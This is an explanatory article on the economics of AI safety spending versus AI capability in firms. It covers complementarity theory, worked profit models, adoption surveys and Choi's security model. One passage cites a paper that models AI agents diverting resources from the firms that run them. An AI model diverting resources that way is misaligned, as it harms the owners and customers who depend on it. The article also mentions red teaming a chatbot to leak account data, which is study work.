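# AI safety practices and AI capability inside firms: complements or substitutes?

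## Safety practices, AI capability and the question of whether they go together

A firm that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) decides how much AI to have and how much to spend on keeping it from doing harm. Economists call the two complements if more of one raises the extra profit from more of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. A firm that moves to stronger AI therefore has a business reason to spend more on safety if the two are complements, and to spend less if they are substitutes. In the second case, anyone who wants the safety work to continue will have to rely on something other than the firm's own interest.

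### What firms do about safety

Safety practices are what a firm does to find, limit and take responsibility for harm from its AI. Companies usually include this work in "responsible AI" (RAI), which also covers fairness, privacy and accountability.

Monitoring means watching AI systems in use, through logs, alerts, human review and audits for unapproved tools. A bank with a customer-service chatbot might log the chatbot's answers and have a clerk read the ones that set off an alert. Evaluation means testing an AI system before or after release. One form of evaluation is red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. For example, the bank might hire people to try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. Governance means the rules and decision rights over AI: policies, approval steps, access limits and named responsible people. The bank might require a named manager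 to sign off before any department connects the chatbot to the payment system.

Specialists largely agree on what the companies that build the most advanced models should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that was sent to 92 experts and answered by 51. It listed 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. About 98% of respondents agreed that these companies should monitor their systems and how people use them, carry out red teaming, and hold an internal review before publication. On average, AI company staff agreed more strongly than academics. Respondents disagreed most often (16.2%) with "avoid capabilities jumps", which asks a company to hold back capability itself rather than just add a safeguard.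 The survey measures opinions about what companies ought to do, from a sample the researchers picked by hand for expertise, and respondents may support a practice without thinking it benefits the company.

The bank in the example is a deployer, a firm that uses AI in its own business. A developer, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, trains models and supplies them to others. Developers are usually deployers too, since their own staff work with the models. For a deployer, capability adoption means using more AI, more capable AI, or AI with wider authority to act. For a developer, it means building and releasing such AI.

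A deployer decides its system's authority exposure, which is the data access, system connections and power to act that the system has in the business, but it cannot retrain a model that it rents. A developer can change the model, and may also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capability levels to the safeguards they require.

### How much AI firms use

By the broadest count, most firms now deploy AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives at almost 6,000 firms in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The most common use was generating text with large language models, at 41% of firms. An earlier UK round included the same question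 and put the share using AI at 61% at the start of 2025. These figures are already becoming out of date. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, wrote in July that they planned an update with more central banks.

Official American figures are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. According to Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, the main reason for the difference is probably who each survey counts. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Allen describes the 78% figure as weighted by employment, so it is closer to the share of the workforce whose employer uses AI.

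Weighting cannot fully explain the gap, though. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 18% of firms use AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment, which still leaves most of the gap to 78%. The questions also differ. The executives chose technologies from a list that included robotics and machine learning for data processing, while the Census asks about use in the last two weeks. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

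Larger firms are more likely to use AI, whichever measure is used. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census release of October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, far above the average for all firms earlier in the year.

### Complements and substitutes in one firm's profits

The definition of complements at the start of this section comes from the economist Francis Edgeworth, and Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, applied it to the way firms organise themselves. It differs from the usual textbook one, in which two inputs are complements if a higher price for one reduces use of the other. Edgeworth's version needs no prices and no smooth quantities. All it needs is that "more" of each activity has a meaning, so it can handle a policy or an approval step as easily as a tonne of steel. (Its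 general mathematical form is supermodularity.)

Suppose a firm can adopt AI or not, and can pay for AI monitoring or not. Doing neither earns 0, and AI alone earns 10. Monitoring alone earns −3, because it costs 3 and there is no AI to monitor. The table shows what follows for three possible values of the profit from doing both.

| | Both earn 12 | Both earn 6 | Both earn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
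| AI alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitoring alone | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| AI and monitoring | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Interaction effect | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| Most profitable choice | Both | AI alone | AI alone |

The interaction effect is the profit with both activities, minus the profit with each alone, plus the profit with neither. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If a firm earns 12 with both AI and monitoring, 10 with AI alone, −3 with monitoring alone and 0 with neither, the effect is 12 − 10 − (−3) + 0, or +5. Monitoring lowers profit by 3 without AI and raises it by 2 with AI, a difference of 5. AI adds 10 to profit without monitoring and 15 with it, which is also a difference of 5. Milgrom and Roberts point out that this symmetry is general, so if monitoring makes AI more valuable to the firm, AI also makes monitoring more valuable.

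If AI and monitoring together earn the firm 6, the interaction effect is −1. Monitoring costs the firm 4 when it uses AI and 3 when it doesn't, perhaps because human reviewers slow the AI down and prevent few losses. The two are therefore substitutes, and the firm uses AI without monitoring.

In the column where AI and monitoring together earn 8, the interaction effect is +1, so the two are complements by definition. The firm still drops the monitoring, because it earns 10 with AI alone. Having AI reduces the loss from monitoring from 3 to 2 but doesn't turn it into a gain. Complementarity concerns how the payoff to monitoring changes when the firm has AI, whereas adoption depends on whether that payoff is above zero. Proof that the two are complements therefore doesn't establish that any firm will monitor.

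A firm can also buy both AI and monitoring software when they are substitutes. If the monitoring software earned 3 by itself, say because it also caught ordinary fraud, and both together earned 12, the interaction effect would be 12 − 10 − 3 + 0, or −1, but the firm would still buy both.

These figures include only the firm's own profit, so they leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the firm. In the earlier example, the firm earns 10 with AI alone and 8 with AI and monitoring. Suppose its unmonitored AI also does 5 worth of damage to customers, who are never compensated, and monitoring would prevent all of it. Counting everyone, AI alone is then worth 5 and AI with monitoring is worth 8, but the firm still chooses AI alone because its own profit is higher.

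### First adoption and further capability

Software for monitoring AI is nearly worthless to a firm that hasn't adopted AI, except for detecting shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the firm's approval. In mid-2026, ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. The gap doesn't measure shadow AI, because the two surveys cover different populations and some of the employees' use is for study or approved by their firms. But it does suggest that some firms are wrong to believe they have no AI use to monitor.

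If we leave shadow AI aside, monitoring in the example costs 3 with or without AI, and without AI it brings in nothing. The interaction effect at first adoption therefore equals the value of monitoring once the firm has AI, before subtracting its cost: 5 in the first column of the table, −1 in the second and 1 in the third. It is positive whenever monitoring does more good than harm, even if the benefit is smaller than the cost. AI and AI-specific monitoring are therefore complements at first adoption in nearly every case one can think of. This result is not very informative, because a firm without AI has no AI to monitor.

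It is unclear whether greater AI capability raises or lowers a firm's gain from monitoring. For example, a firm might already have a chatbot that drafts replies for its staff and earns the firm 10 unmonitored and 11 monitored. The firm could replace it with an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and let the agent issue refunds. Suppose the agent earns 16 unmonitored. If it earns 20 monitored, the gain from monitoring rises from 1 to 4, an interaction effect of +3, and the firm has more reason to monitor than before. If it earns 15 monitored, the gain falls from 1 to −1, an interaction effect of −2, and the firm stops monitoring.

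Either outcome is plausible. An agent that can pay out money has greater authority exposure, so each mistake can cost more, which is a reason to monitor it. But a stronger model may make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, and having a reviewer approve every refund uses up much of the time the agent saves. The definition of complements doesn't determine which effect is larger.

"More monitoring" can mean more in total or more per system. A firm that goes from one chatbot to ten agents and doubles its review staff has twice as much monitoring in total but a fifth as much per system. Whether its safety spending has kept up with its AI therefore depends on the measure.

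Most of the available figures on AI use measure first adoption. Yotzov and colleagues note that their own data record whether a firm uses AI, not how intensively. Statisticians who have looked at intensity have found little of it. According to ONS, the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. Just 10% of adopters said they used AI extensively. ONS warns that counting technologies is an imperfect measure of intensity, because one system used for everything would count as one, and its question about extensive use is new. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption among American workers "widespread but shallow", since workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks,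 but within most of them fewer than half of workers do.

Large companies seem to be moving further than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, finds that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Yotzov and colleagues are wary of McKinsey's previous survey because paid internet surveys cannot guarantee that their respondents are really executives, so the levels deserve some caution. Still, a firm that is scaling agents faces the choice between 16 and 20, or 16 and 15, unlike a firm that has just bought its first chatbot.

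### Profit, co-adoption and model performance

People who say that safety and capability "go together" may mean quite different things. The claim in the sections above is that having more of one raises the profit from the other. This is hard to observe because a firm's accounts show only what it earned from the choice it made, not what it would have earned from the other three.

Co-adoption, which is much easier to see, means that firms with one practice tend to have the other, whatever the reason. Firm size alone can produce it. Imagine 100 large firms, of which 60 use AI and 60 have a written AI policy, and 100 small firms where both numbers are 20. Within each group, AI use and having a policy are unrelated. Yet when the groups are pooled, half of the AI users have a policy, compared with a third of the non-users, which looks like complementarity. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger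 and more productive firms are more likely to use AI, and such firms may well be more likely to have a compliance department too. Practices can also be complements without being adopted together. AI and monitoring are complements for the firm that earns 8 from using both, but a survey would show only that it uses AI.

Engineers often mean something else, a technical link between a model's safety and its performance. Training a model to follow instructions more exactly might make it both more useful and less dangerous. Or a safeguard might carry a safety tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to reach a given level of safety. This link affects whether a safeguard is profitable but doesn't determine it. A filter that makes the bank's chatbot slower and more prone to refuse has a safety tax, but the bank may still gladly use it if one leaked balance would cost more than a year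 of slow answers. A safeguard that doesn't reduce performance at all can still go unused if it takes staff time to set up and the harm it prevents would have fallen on somebody else.

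## What complementarity theory predicts

When AI capability becomes more profitable, a firm will want more of it. Whether the firm will also want more safety depends on whether the two are complements and whether it can spend more on both. Economists can state these conditions fairly precisely using a theory from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics.

### From lattices to factories

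Milgrom and Roberts trace the theory to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s. Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave general conditions under which the best solution to a problem rises whenever some number in the problem rises. (Minimising a submodular function is the same job as maximising a supermodular one, which is the kind that represents complements.)

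Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used complementarity to explain why factories were changing so many things at once. Mass production was giving way to plants that made many products, emphasised quality, responded quickly to the market, and used advanced equipment and new forms of organisation. A single model of a profit-maximising firm could explain many of these changes. The theory doesn't require choices to vary continuously, so it could handle all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to reorganise a plant. Milgrom and Roberts later applied it to large Japanese corporations and to the Lincoln Electric Company.

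By the time Brynjolfsson and Milgrom (2012) published *Complementarity in Organizations* in *The Handbook of Organizational Economics*, researchers were also applying the idea to information technology. They expected a firm that both bought computers and reorganised its work to gain more than the sum of the gains from doing each alone.

### Increasing differences, supermodularity and the theorem

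Let F(c, s) be a firm's profit when it has capability c and safety s. Raising capability from c to a higher level c′ changes profit by F(c′, s) − F(c, s). F has increasing differences if this change does not decrease as s increases.

Supermodularity extends the idea to any number of activities. Take two plans, x and y, each of which lists an amount for every activity. Let x ∨ y be the plan with the larger amount of each activity, and x ∧ y the plan with the smaller amount of each. F is supermodular if, for every pair of plans,

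F(x ∨ y) + F(x ∧ y) ≥ F(x) + F(y).

If x is AI alone and y is monitoring alone, then x ∨ y is both and x ∧ y is neither, so the inequality means the interaction effect defined earlier is not negative. With more than two activities, it is enough to check each pair.

Now suppose the firm picks its plan from a set L of feasible plans to maximise F(x, θ), where θ is something outside its control, such as the price of its product. The main theorem, which economists call monotone comparative statics, has three conditions. F must be supermodular in x. It must also have increasing differences in x and θ, so that a higher θ never makes doing more less attractive. Finally, L must be a sublattice, which means that if the firm can choose x and can choose y, it can also choose x ∨ y and x ∧ y. Writing x*(θ) for the best plan, the conclusion is that

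θ ≤ θ′ implies x*(θ) ≤ x*(θ′).

In words, if activities are complements, anything that raises the return to one of them raises the best level of them all, or at least lowers none. (If several plans tie for best, this holds for a suitable choice among them.)

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It is weaker than supermodularity because it depends only on how the firm ranks its plans, not on how much their profits differ.

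### A firm that chooses capability and safety

Take a firm whose profit is

Rc + s + kcs − c²/2 − s²/2.

Each unit of capability earns R before costs, and each unit of safety earns 1. The squared terms are costs, which rise faster as the firm does more of either. The interaction term kcs means that each extra unit of safety adds k to the value of each unit of capability, and vice versa. Capability and safety are complements if k is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

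One more unit of capability adds about R + ks − c to profit, and one more unit of safety adds about 1 + kc − s. The firm keeps going until both are zero, so c = R + ks and s = 1 + kc. Solving the pair gives

c = (R + k)/(1 − k²) and s = (1 + kR)/(1 − k²).

With k = 0.5 and R = 1, the best plan is 2 units each of capability and safety. Suppose R then rises to 2, perhaps because customers will pay more for what the AI does. The best level of capability rises to 3.33. The best level of safety also rises, to 2.67, even though R multiplies only c and so doesn't affect safety directly.

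Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, split such a change into a direct effect and an indirect one. The direct effect is the rise in the best capability from 2 to 3 when R increases and safety stays at 2. The indirect effect comes from the adjustments that follow. At a capability of 3, the best safety is 2.5, which raises the best capability to 3.25, and the increases continue in smaller and smaller steps until capability reaches 3.33 and safety reaches 2.67.

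With k = −0.5, the firm starts with 0.67 units each of capability and safety. When R rises to 2, the firm adds capability. Each added unit lowers the value of a unit of safety by 0.5, so the firm cuts safety and ends up with 2 units of capability and no safety. The theorem also covers this case if we treat "less safety" as the activity, because less safety and more capability are complements.

The theorem is about totals. With k = 0.5, safety per unit of capability fell from 1 to 0.8.

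The theorem also applies when the return to safety rises. Suppose R stays at 1 but a unit of safety becomes worth 2, say because an insurer starts to reward it. With k = 0.5, the firm raises safety to 3.33 and capability to 2.67. Anyone who makes safety more valuable to such a firm should expect its AI capability to rise too.

Firms seldom reach their new best plan in one move. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, add a cost of changing course and find that the predicted direction of change holds for almost any such cost, as long as changing nothing costs less than changing something. The response is smaller in the short run than in the long run. A firm that can buy capability in a week but needs a year to hire and train reviewers might spend that year with capability at 3 and safety still at 2. A survey during that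 year would show capability up by half and safety unchanged, even though the two are complements.

### Why practices change in clusters

Large Japanese companies used to guarantee long-term employment to their permanent staff and hire almost entirely at entry level. Milgrom and Roberts argue that each policy made the other more valuable. When no major company hires people in mid-career, workers who lose their jobs are unlikely to find similar ones, so they value the guarantee more. The guarantee is also easier to keep when rivals cannot hire away the best staff and leave the company with the rest. A firm with one policy therefore had a reason to adopt the other, which is how clusters of practices form. Foreign companies that copied single features of the Japanese system often gained little, while some that adopted many at once did well.

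The worked example can produce the same kind of failure. Keep k = 0.5 and R = 1, but suppose that a firm can add capability only as a whole new system and safety only as a whole new review department, each of size 3. Either one alone then earns 3 − 4.5, a loss of 1.5, while both together earn 3 + 3 + 4.5 − 9, a profit of 1.5. A firm that has neither and adds only one will see its profits fall, and it may give up before adding the other. For example, a bank's refund agent might lose money because nobody has set payment limits, or a bank might hire people to check an agent's refunds before it has an agent.

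Brynjolfsson's *The Matrix of Change* describes a grid on which managers mark how their important practices interact, to predict where the move from an old practice to a new one will be hardest. They can then decide how fast to make the changes, in what order and at which site. MacroMed, a large medical products company, used the grid.

When capability and safety are complements, a firm also loses less by missing its best levels of both in the same direction than by missing them by the same amounts in opposite directions. If the firm in the example (with k = 0.5 again, and free to choose any amounts) overshoots both by 1, it loses 0.5. If it overshoots capability by 1 and undershoots safety by 1, it loses 1.5.

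Decline can also spread through a cluster. Suppose R = 2 and the firm loses its whole safety team for an unrelated reason, so that s drops from 2.67 to 0. Its best level of capability falls from 3.33 to 2. If k were −0.5 and R were 1, losing the team would instead raise the best level of capability from 0.67 to 1. What a firm does with its AI after losing its safety staff may therefore be better evidence of whether safety and capability are complements than the loss itself.

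### When capability and safety share a budget

So far the firm has been free to spend more on both. Now suppose its budget is fixed at c + s = 4, the total it chose when R was 1 and k was 0.5. When R rises to 2, the firm would raise its total spending to 6 if it had no limit.

At 2 units of each, a little more capability would now add to profit at a rate of 1 per unit, and a little more safety would add nothing. The firm therefore moves money from safety to capability. As it does, the return to more capability falls and the return to more safety rises, until both equal 0.5 at 2.33 units of capability and 1.67 units of safety, a sixth less safety than before.

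The interaction is unchanged, with k still at 0.5. The firm would buy more safety if it had more money, since an extra unit would now add 0.5 to profit, up from nothing before. It cuts safety because capability has become the better use of its limited funds.

The theorem does not apply here because the feasible set is not a sublattice. The firm can afford 2 units of each, or 2.33 of capability with 1.67 of safety. A sublattice containing both combinations would also contain the larger amount of each, 2.33 and 2, but that costs 4.33, which is over budget. Quah, in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, points out that budget sets generally have this problem, which is why economists have applied the theory mostly to changes in returns and seldom to changes in what a firm or household can afford.

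The theorem still holds under separate ceilings on capability and safety, or under a rule that safety must be at least half of capability, because these limits never force a firm to give up one to have more of the other. It may fail under a cap on the sum of the two.

*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) shows that the theory can be built on a condition weaker than a lattice, but this doesn't restore the result when there is a budget. For any two feasible plans, there must still be a feasible plan with at least as much of everything as either. No such plan exists for two different plans that each use up the whole budget.

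Quah shows that a larger budget does raise both activities if profit is supermodular and also concave, which roughly means that returns diminish. In the example, with R at 2, a budget of 4.67 would be just enough to keep safety at 2, and a larger budget would increase safety.

The table gives the best level of safety for three firms that differ only in k. In the last column, each firm's budget stays at the amount it chose when R was 1.

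| | R = 1 | R = 2, free to spend more | R = 2, budget frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (k = 0.5) | 2 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Unrelated (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Substitutes (k = −0.5) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

All three firms cut safety when the budget is frozen, so a cut alone doesn't prove that safety and capability are substitutes. The firm for which they are complements makes the smallest cut, but an outsider who saw only that cut, and didn't know R or the costs, couldn't work out k from it. It would help to know whether the firm was short of money at the time, or of chips, or of hours from good engineers who could work on either the product or its safeguards.

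Growth in both capability and safety doesn't prove that they are complements, either. They are substitutes for the firm with k = −0.5, but if the returns to both double, its best levels of both also double, from 0.67 to 1.33. This might happen if a new liability law arrived in the same year as a better model. Researchers who test for complementarity statistically therefore look for events that change the return to only one activity.

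### Outsiders, short horizons and unlike safety practices

The theorem is about what is best for whoever is choosing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who decide how much AI capacity to install. They account for what their own firm's AI agents will divert, but they take the economy-wide risk as given, because it depends on diversion across all firms and one small firm can hardly change it. Each owner therefore installs capacity until the cost of another unit equals the present value of the extra dividends, without counting what that unit adds to the economy-wide risk.

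In the worked example, suppose that each unit of capability does 1 unit of harm to outsiders and each unit of safety prevents 1. With k = 0.5 and R = 2, the firm still chooses 3.33 of capability and 2.67 of safety, as before. The best choice for the firm and outsiders combined is 2.67 of capability and 3.33 of safety. The firm raised its safety when R went up, as the theorem predicts for complements, but it still chooses too little.

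Managers with short horizons may cut safety work when a far-sighted owner would increase it. Dekel and colleagues find that a series of short-lived decision makers moves in the same direction as one who plans far ahead, though possibly more slowly. However, their model assumes that the short-lived decision makers get the same payoff in each period as the far-sighted one would, and differ only in ignoring how today's choice affects later adjustment costs. Safety work often costs money now and prevents an accident years later. Suppose k = 0.5 is the sum of −0.5 this year, because reviews slow the AI down, and +1 later, from prevented accidents. A manager who expects to have left by then acts as though k were −0.5, and responds to a higher R by cutting safety from 0.67 to 0. An owner who counted both parts would have raised it from 2 to 2.67.

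Pressure on profits can shorten horizons further. In their account of Japan, Milgrom and Roberts suggest that when profits are low, investors care less about a firm's reputation and more about current returns, and may then be tempted to break the firm's promises to its staff. They could be tempted to break a promise to customers about safety for the same reason.

The example also treats safety as a single thing, but in practice one safety measure can replace another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that rely on a common AI provider. When the provider invests more in safety, the firms invest less, in some cases nothing, but total investment doesn't fall as a result. Anyone who looked only at the firms' own spending would wrongly conclude that total safety investment had fallen.

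The same can happen inside one firm. Suppose safety consists of automated monitoring and human review, each of which earns 1 per unit and has the same kind of cost as before. Both are complements to capability, with k = 0.5 for automated monitoring and k = 0.1 for human review. But they catch many of the same errors, so each unit of one lowers the value of a unit of the other by 0.5. When R rises from 1 to 2, the best level of automated monitoring rises from 1.83 to 2.67, and the best level of human review falls from 0.28 to 0. The firm has more safety in total, and it did not drop human review for lack of money. A survey that asked only about human review would show the firm dropping a safety practice as its AI capability grew.

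## Why wider AI use can raise the return on monitoring and access limits

The worked example in the last section assumed a value for k, the number that determines whether capability and safety are complements or substitutes. A model of corporate cybersecurity instead derives the link from the damage attackers can do. When a firm hands more of its work to AI, an attacker who gets in through the AI can do more damage, so a dollar spent on keeping attackers out prevents more harm. Other economists reach a similar result without attackers, arguing that AI makes work so cheap to produce that competent checking becomes the scarce input.

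### A firm that chooses AI use and security together

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). The security spending pays for monitoring, threat detection, incident response and the enforcement of access rules.

The firm takes three other numbers as given: the AI's capability, θ; the firm's readiness, μ, which reflects how well its processes and staff are prepared to use AI; and the loss if an attacker gets in, λ. This loss depends largely on access limits the firm has built up over years, such as keeping data stores separate and giving each system only the permissions it needs.

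The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

Each unit of AI earns θ + μ. The term α²/2 is the cost of reorganising work around AI, which rises faster as the firm uses more of it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which is one half when the firm spends as much on security as it deploys in AI. A breach costs λαθ. This loss rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI more authority, as the bank did with its refund agent.

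One more unit of security spending changes profit by λθα²/(α + d)² − 1. If λθ is 1 or less, this is never positive and the firm spends nothing. (The formula then puts the chance of a breach at 1. Choi takes this to mean that the extra exposure from AI is undefended, not that the firm is certain to be attacked.) If λθ is more than 1, the firm keeps spending until the gain reaches zero, at

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

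To see whether deployment and security are complements, we need to know how the gain from security changes as deployment rises. The answer is the cross-partial derivative of profit,

2λθαd/(α + d)³,

which is positive whenever the firm has some of both. A positive cross-partial is the smooth version of the positive interaction effect defined earlier, so the two are complements.

Suppose λ = 2, μ = 3 and θ = 2. If the firm has 1 unit of AI, spending 2 on security raises its profit from 0.5 to 1.17. If it has 2 units, the same spending raises profit from 0 to 2. The difference between these gains, 1.33, is the interaction effect. Security also increases the firm's use of AI. If the firm couldn't buy any security, it would use only 1 unit of AI, half as much as it would with the best level of security.

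Putting the best d back into the profit function gives the best deployment:

α = μ + θ(1 − λ) if λθ is 1 or less, and

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) if λθ is more than 1.

Choi requires λ to be below μ + 1, since otherwise the firm may do best with no AI at all. The table keeps λ at 2 and μ at 3 as the AI improves.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Security spending | 0 | 2 | 12 |
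| Security spending per unit of AI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of a breach | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Profit | 3.13 | 2 | 8 |

Security spending rises with each increase in capability, and it rises faster than AI use. When capability goes from 2 to 8, the firm doubles its AI use and spends six times as much on security.

### Why a better model can mean less AI

When capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm cuts its deployment by a fifth because each unit of AI earns 1.5 more but costs 2 more. Security spending rises from 0 to 1 per unit, and the expected breach loss per unit still rises from 1 to 2.

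As capability increases from 2 to 8, deployment rises again. Each unit earns 6 more, while the combined cost of security and expected losses rises only from 3 to 7. Earnings grow in proportion to capability, but once the firm is defending itself, this cost grows with the square root of capability, so earnings eventually grow faster. Deployment stops falling and starts rising at θ = λ. If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls as the AI improves.

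Choi calls this fall the deployment paradox, and it affects which model a firm wants. The firm in the table earns 3.13 with the weak model and 2 with the middling one, so it would turn down that upgrade even if it were free. It would accept a new model only if its capability were above 4.5. (Choi notes that competition might push a firm to upgrade anyway.)

The theorem in the last section doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when a higher θ never makes any activity less attractive. Here, better AI always makes security more attractive but can make further deployment less attractive. AI use and security are complements throughout, but when the firm moves from 0.5 to 2, AI use falls and security spending rises because each unit of AI becomes more dangerous. An outsider who saw only those changes might conclude that the two are substitutes.

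Choi also uses IBM's figures on the average cost of a data breach to rank industries by λ. In that exercise, healthcare and financial firms reject an upgrade from 0.5 to 2, while retail and industrial firms accept it. The values for capability and readiness are invented, so the result illustrates the formula but is not evidence about hospitals or banks.

### Access limits in place of monitoring

If the firm tightens its access limits so that λ falls from 2 to 0.5, with θ still at 2, deployment rises from 2 to 4 and security spending falls from 2 to 0. Profit rises from 2 to 8.

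The bank from earlier might do this by letting its refund agent pay out at most $50 at a time, and only to the account that made the original payment. An attacker who took over the agent could then steal very little. The bank could let the agent handle many more cases, and might reasonably stop paying someone to watch it. In this example, access limits complement AI use and substitute for monitoring.

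Access limits also become more valuable as the AI improves. Cutting λ from 2 to 0.5 adds 6 to profit when θ is 2 and 24 when θ is 8. If rebuilding the access rules cost 10, the firm would keep the old ones at the lower capability and replace them at the higher one. Choi concludes that governance investment and AI deployment are complements. But because each further improvement to old systems tends to cost more than the last, a firm may knowingly leave some of the weakness in place. Choi shows this in an extension and calls the result "rational security debt".

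Tighter access limits can raise or lower the total monitoring budget. If λ starts at 3.125, the firm deploys 1 unit of AI and spends 1.5 on monitoring. Cutting λ to 2 raises both deployment and monitoring spending to 2. Spending per unit of AI falls from 1.5 to 1, but the firm has twice as much AI to protect. In the model, better access limits always reduce spending per unit if the firm was already spending something. A smaller monitoring budget alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a firm has become careless or has restricted what its AI can do.

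People who work with AI agents similarly seem to replace one kind of checking with another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. This doesn't prove that experience caused the difference, since people who stick with a coding agent may differ from those who have just started. The comparison also concerns individual users rather than company policy.

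### How much depends on the assumptions

Choi's most important assumption is that AI systems get more authority as they become more capable. Choi presents this as a description of firms whose controls have fallen behind, not as a law about AI. In support, Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. The survey is evidence of loose controls, but it doesn't show that more capable models get more authority, and Choi says no existing dataset records this.

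The results change a good deal if authority grows at a different rate. Suppose the firm fixes its AI's authority at 1, however capable the AI becomes, with λ = 2 and μ = 3 as before. When θ rises from 2 to 8, deployment rises from 3.17 to 9.17 and security spending from 1.31 to 3.80. The paradox disappears, and security spending grows only in proportion to AI use, at 0.41 per unit.

If authority instead grows with the square of capability, deployment keeps falling as the AI improves, and the firm stops using AI once θ passes about 2.2. The model therefore supports a fairly firm conclusion about whether AI use raises the return to security, but a much less firm one about whether better AI leads to more AI use.

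Choi also assumes that the firm knows how much it stands to lose. Suppose θ and λ are both 2, but the firm believes that λ is 0.5. It deploys 4 units of AI, spends nothing on security and expects a profit of 8, when on average it will lose 4. Deployment and security are still complements in its true profits, but the firm bases its decisions on its mistaken estimate. This seems a realistic worry for new kinds of AI agent, since few firms have seen enough breaches of them to estimate the damage.

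Choi's main model counts only the firm's own losses, but an extension adds losses to others. Suppose that for every dollar the firm loses in a breach, its customers and partners lose another 56 cents. With θ and λ both at 2, the firm still chooses 2 units of AI and 2 of security spending, while the best combination for everyone together is 1 unit of AI and 1.5 of security spending. The firm therefore uses too much AI and spends too little on security per unit of AI, even though its total security spending is higher than in the best combination. A regulator who could limit only deployment would cap it at about 0.88 units, and the firm would then cut its security spending to 0.88 as well, because the two are complements.

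The model has other omissions that could push the answer either way. Its attackers don't respond to what the firm does, though a widely deployed and capable agent is presumably a more tempting target. It also leaves out AI's ability to help detect intrusions and enforce access rules, which might make each unit of protection cheaper. Choi mentions both as topics for later work.

In the model, security spending also never slows the AI down. At the best plan for θ = 2, the cross-partial is 0.5, the same as k in the earlier example of complements. If each unit of security reduced the value of each unit of AI by more than 0.5, the two would be substitutes at that point.

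### When checking becomes the scarce input

A bank's AI agents might make a thousand loan decisions in the time a loan officer needs to review one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this imbalance will come to dominate the economy. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of having a person verify the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

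They write the cost of verifying a task as

wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ the verifier's experience.

The time in this formula is how long someone has to answer for the decision before anyone can tell whether it was right, not the time spent reading. A firm automates a task if AI does it for less than a person's wage, and verifies the result if checking it costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it is willing to pay.

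Suppose that a bank discovers a wrong refund after 2 months and a bad loan after 20, and that its verifier has a wage of 1 and experience of 2. Verifying a refund then costs 1 and verifying a loan costs 10. If the bank will pay up to 6 to verify a decision, it verifies refunds but not loans. Ten times as much computing power would make both decisions much cheaper to automate but wouldn't change the cost of verifying them.

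A verifier with twice the experience would lower the cost per loan to 5, which is within the budget, but only at the same wage. If that verifier earned 2.5 times as much, the cost would be 12.5. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be common among top experts, whose pay may rise faster than their speed.

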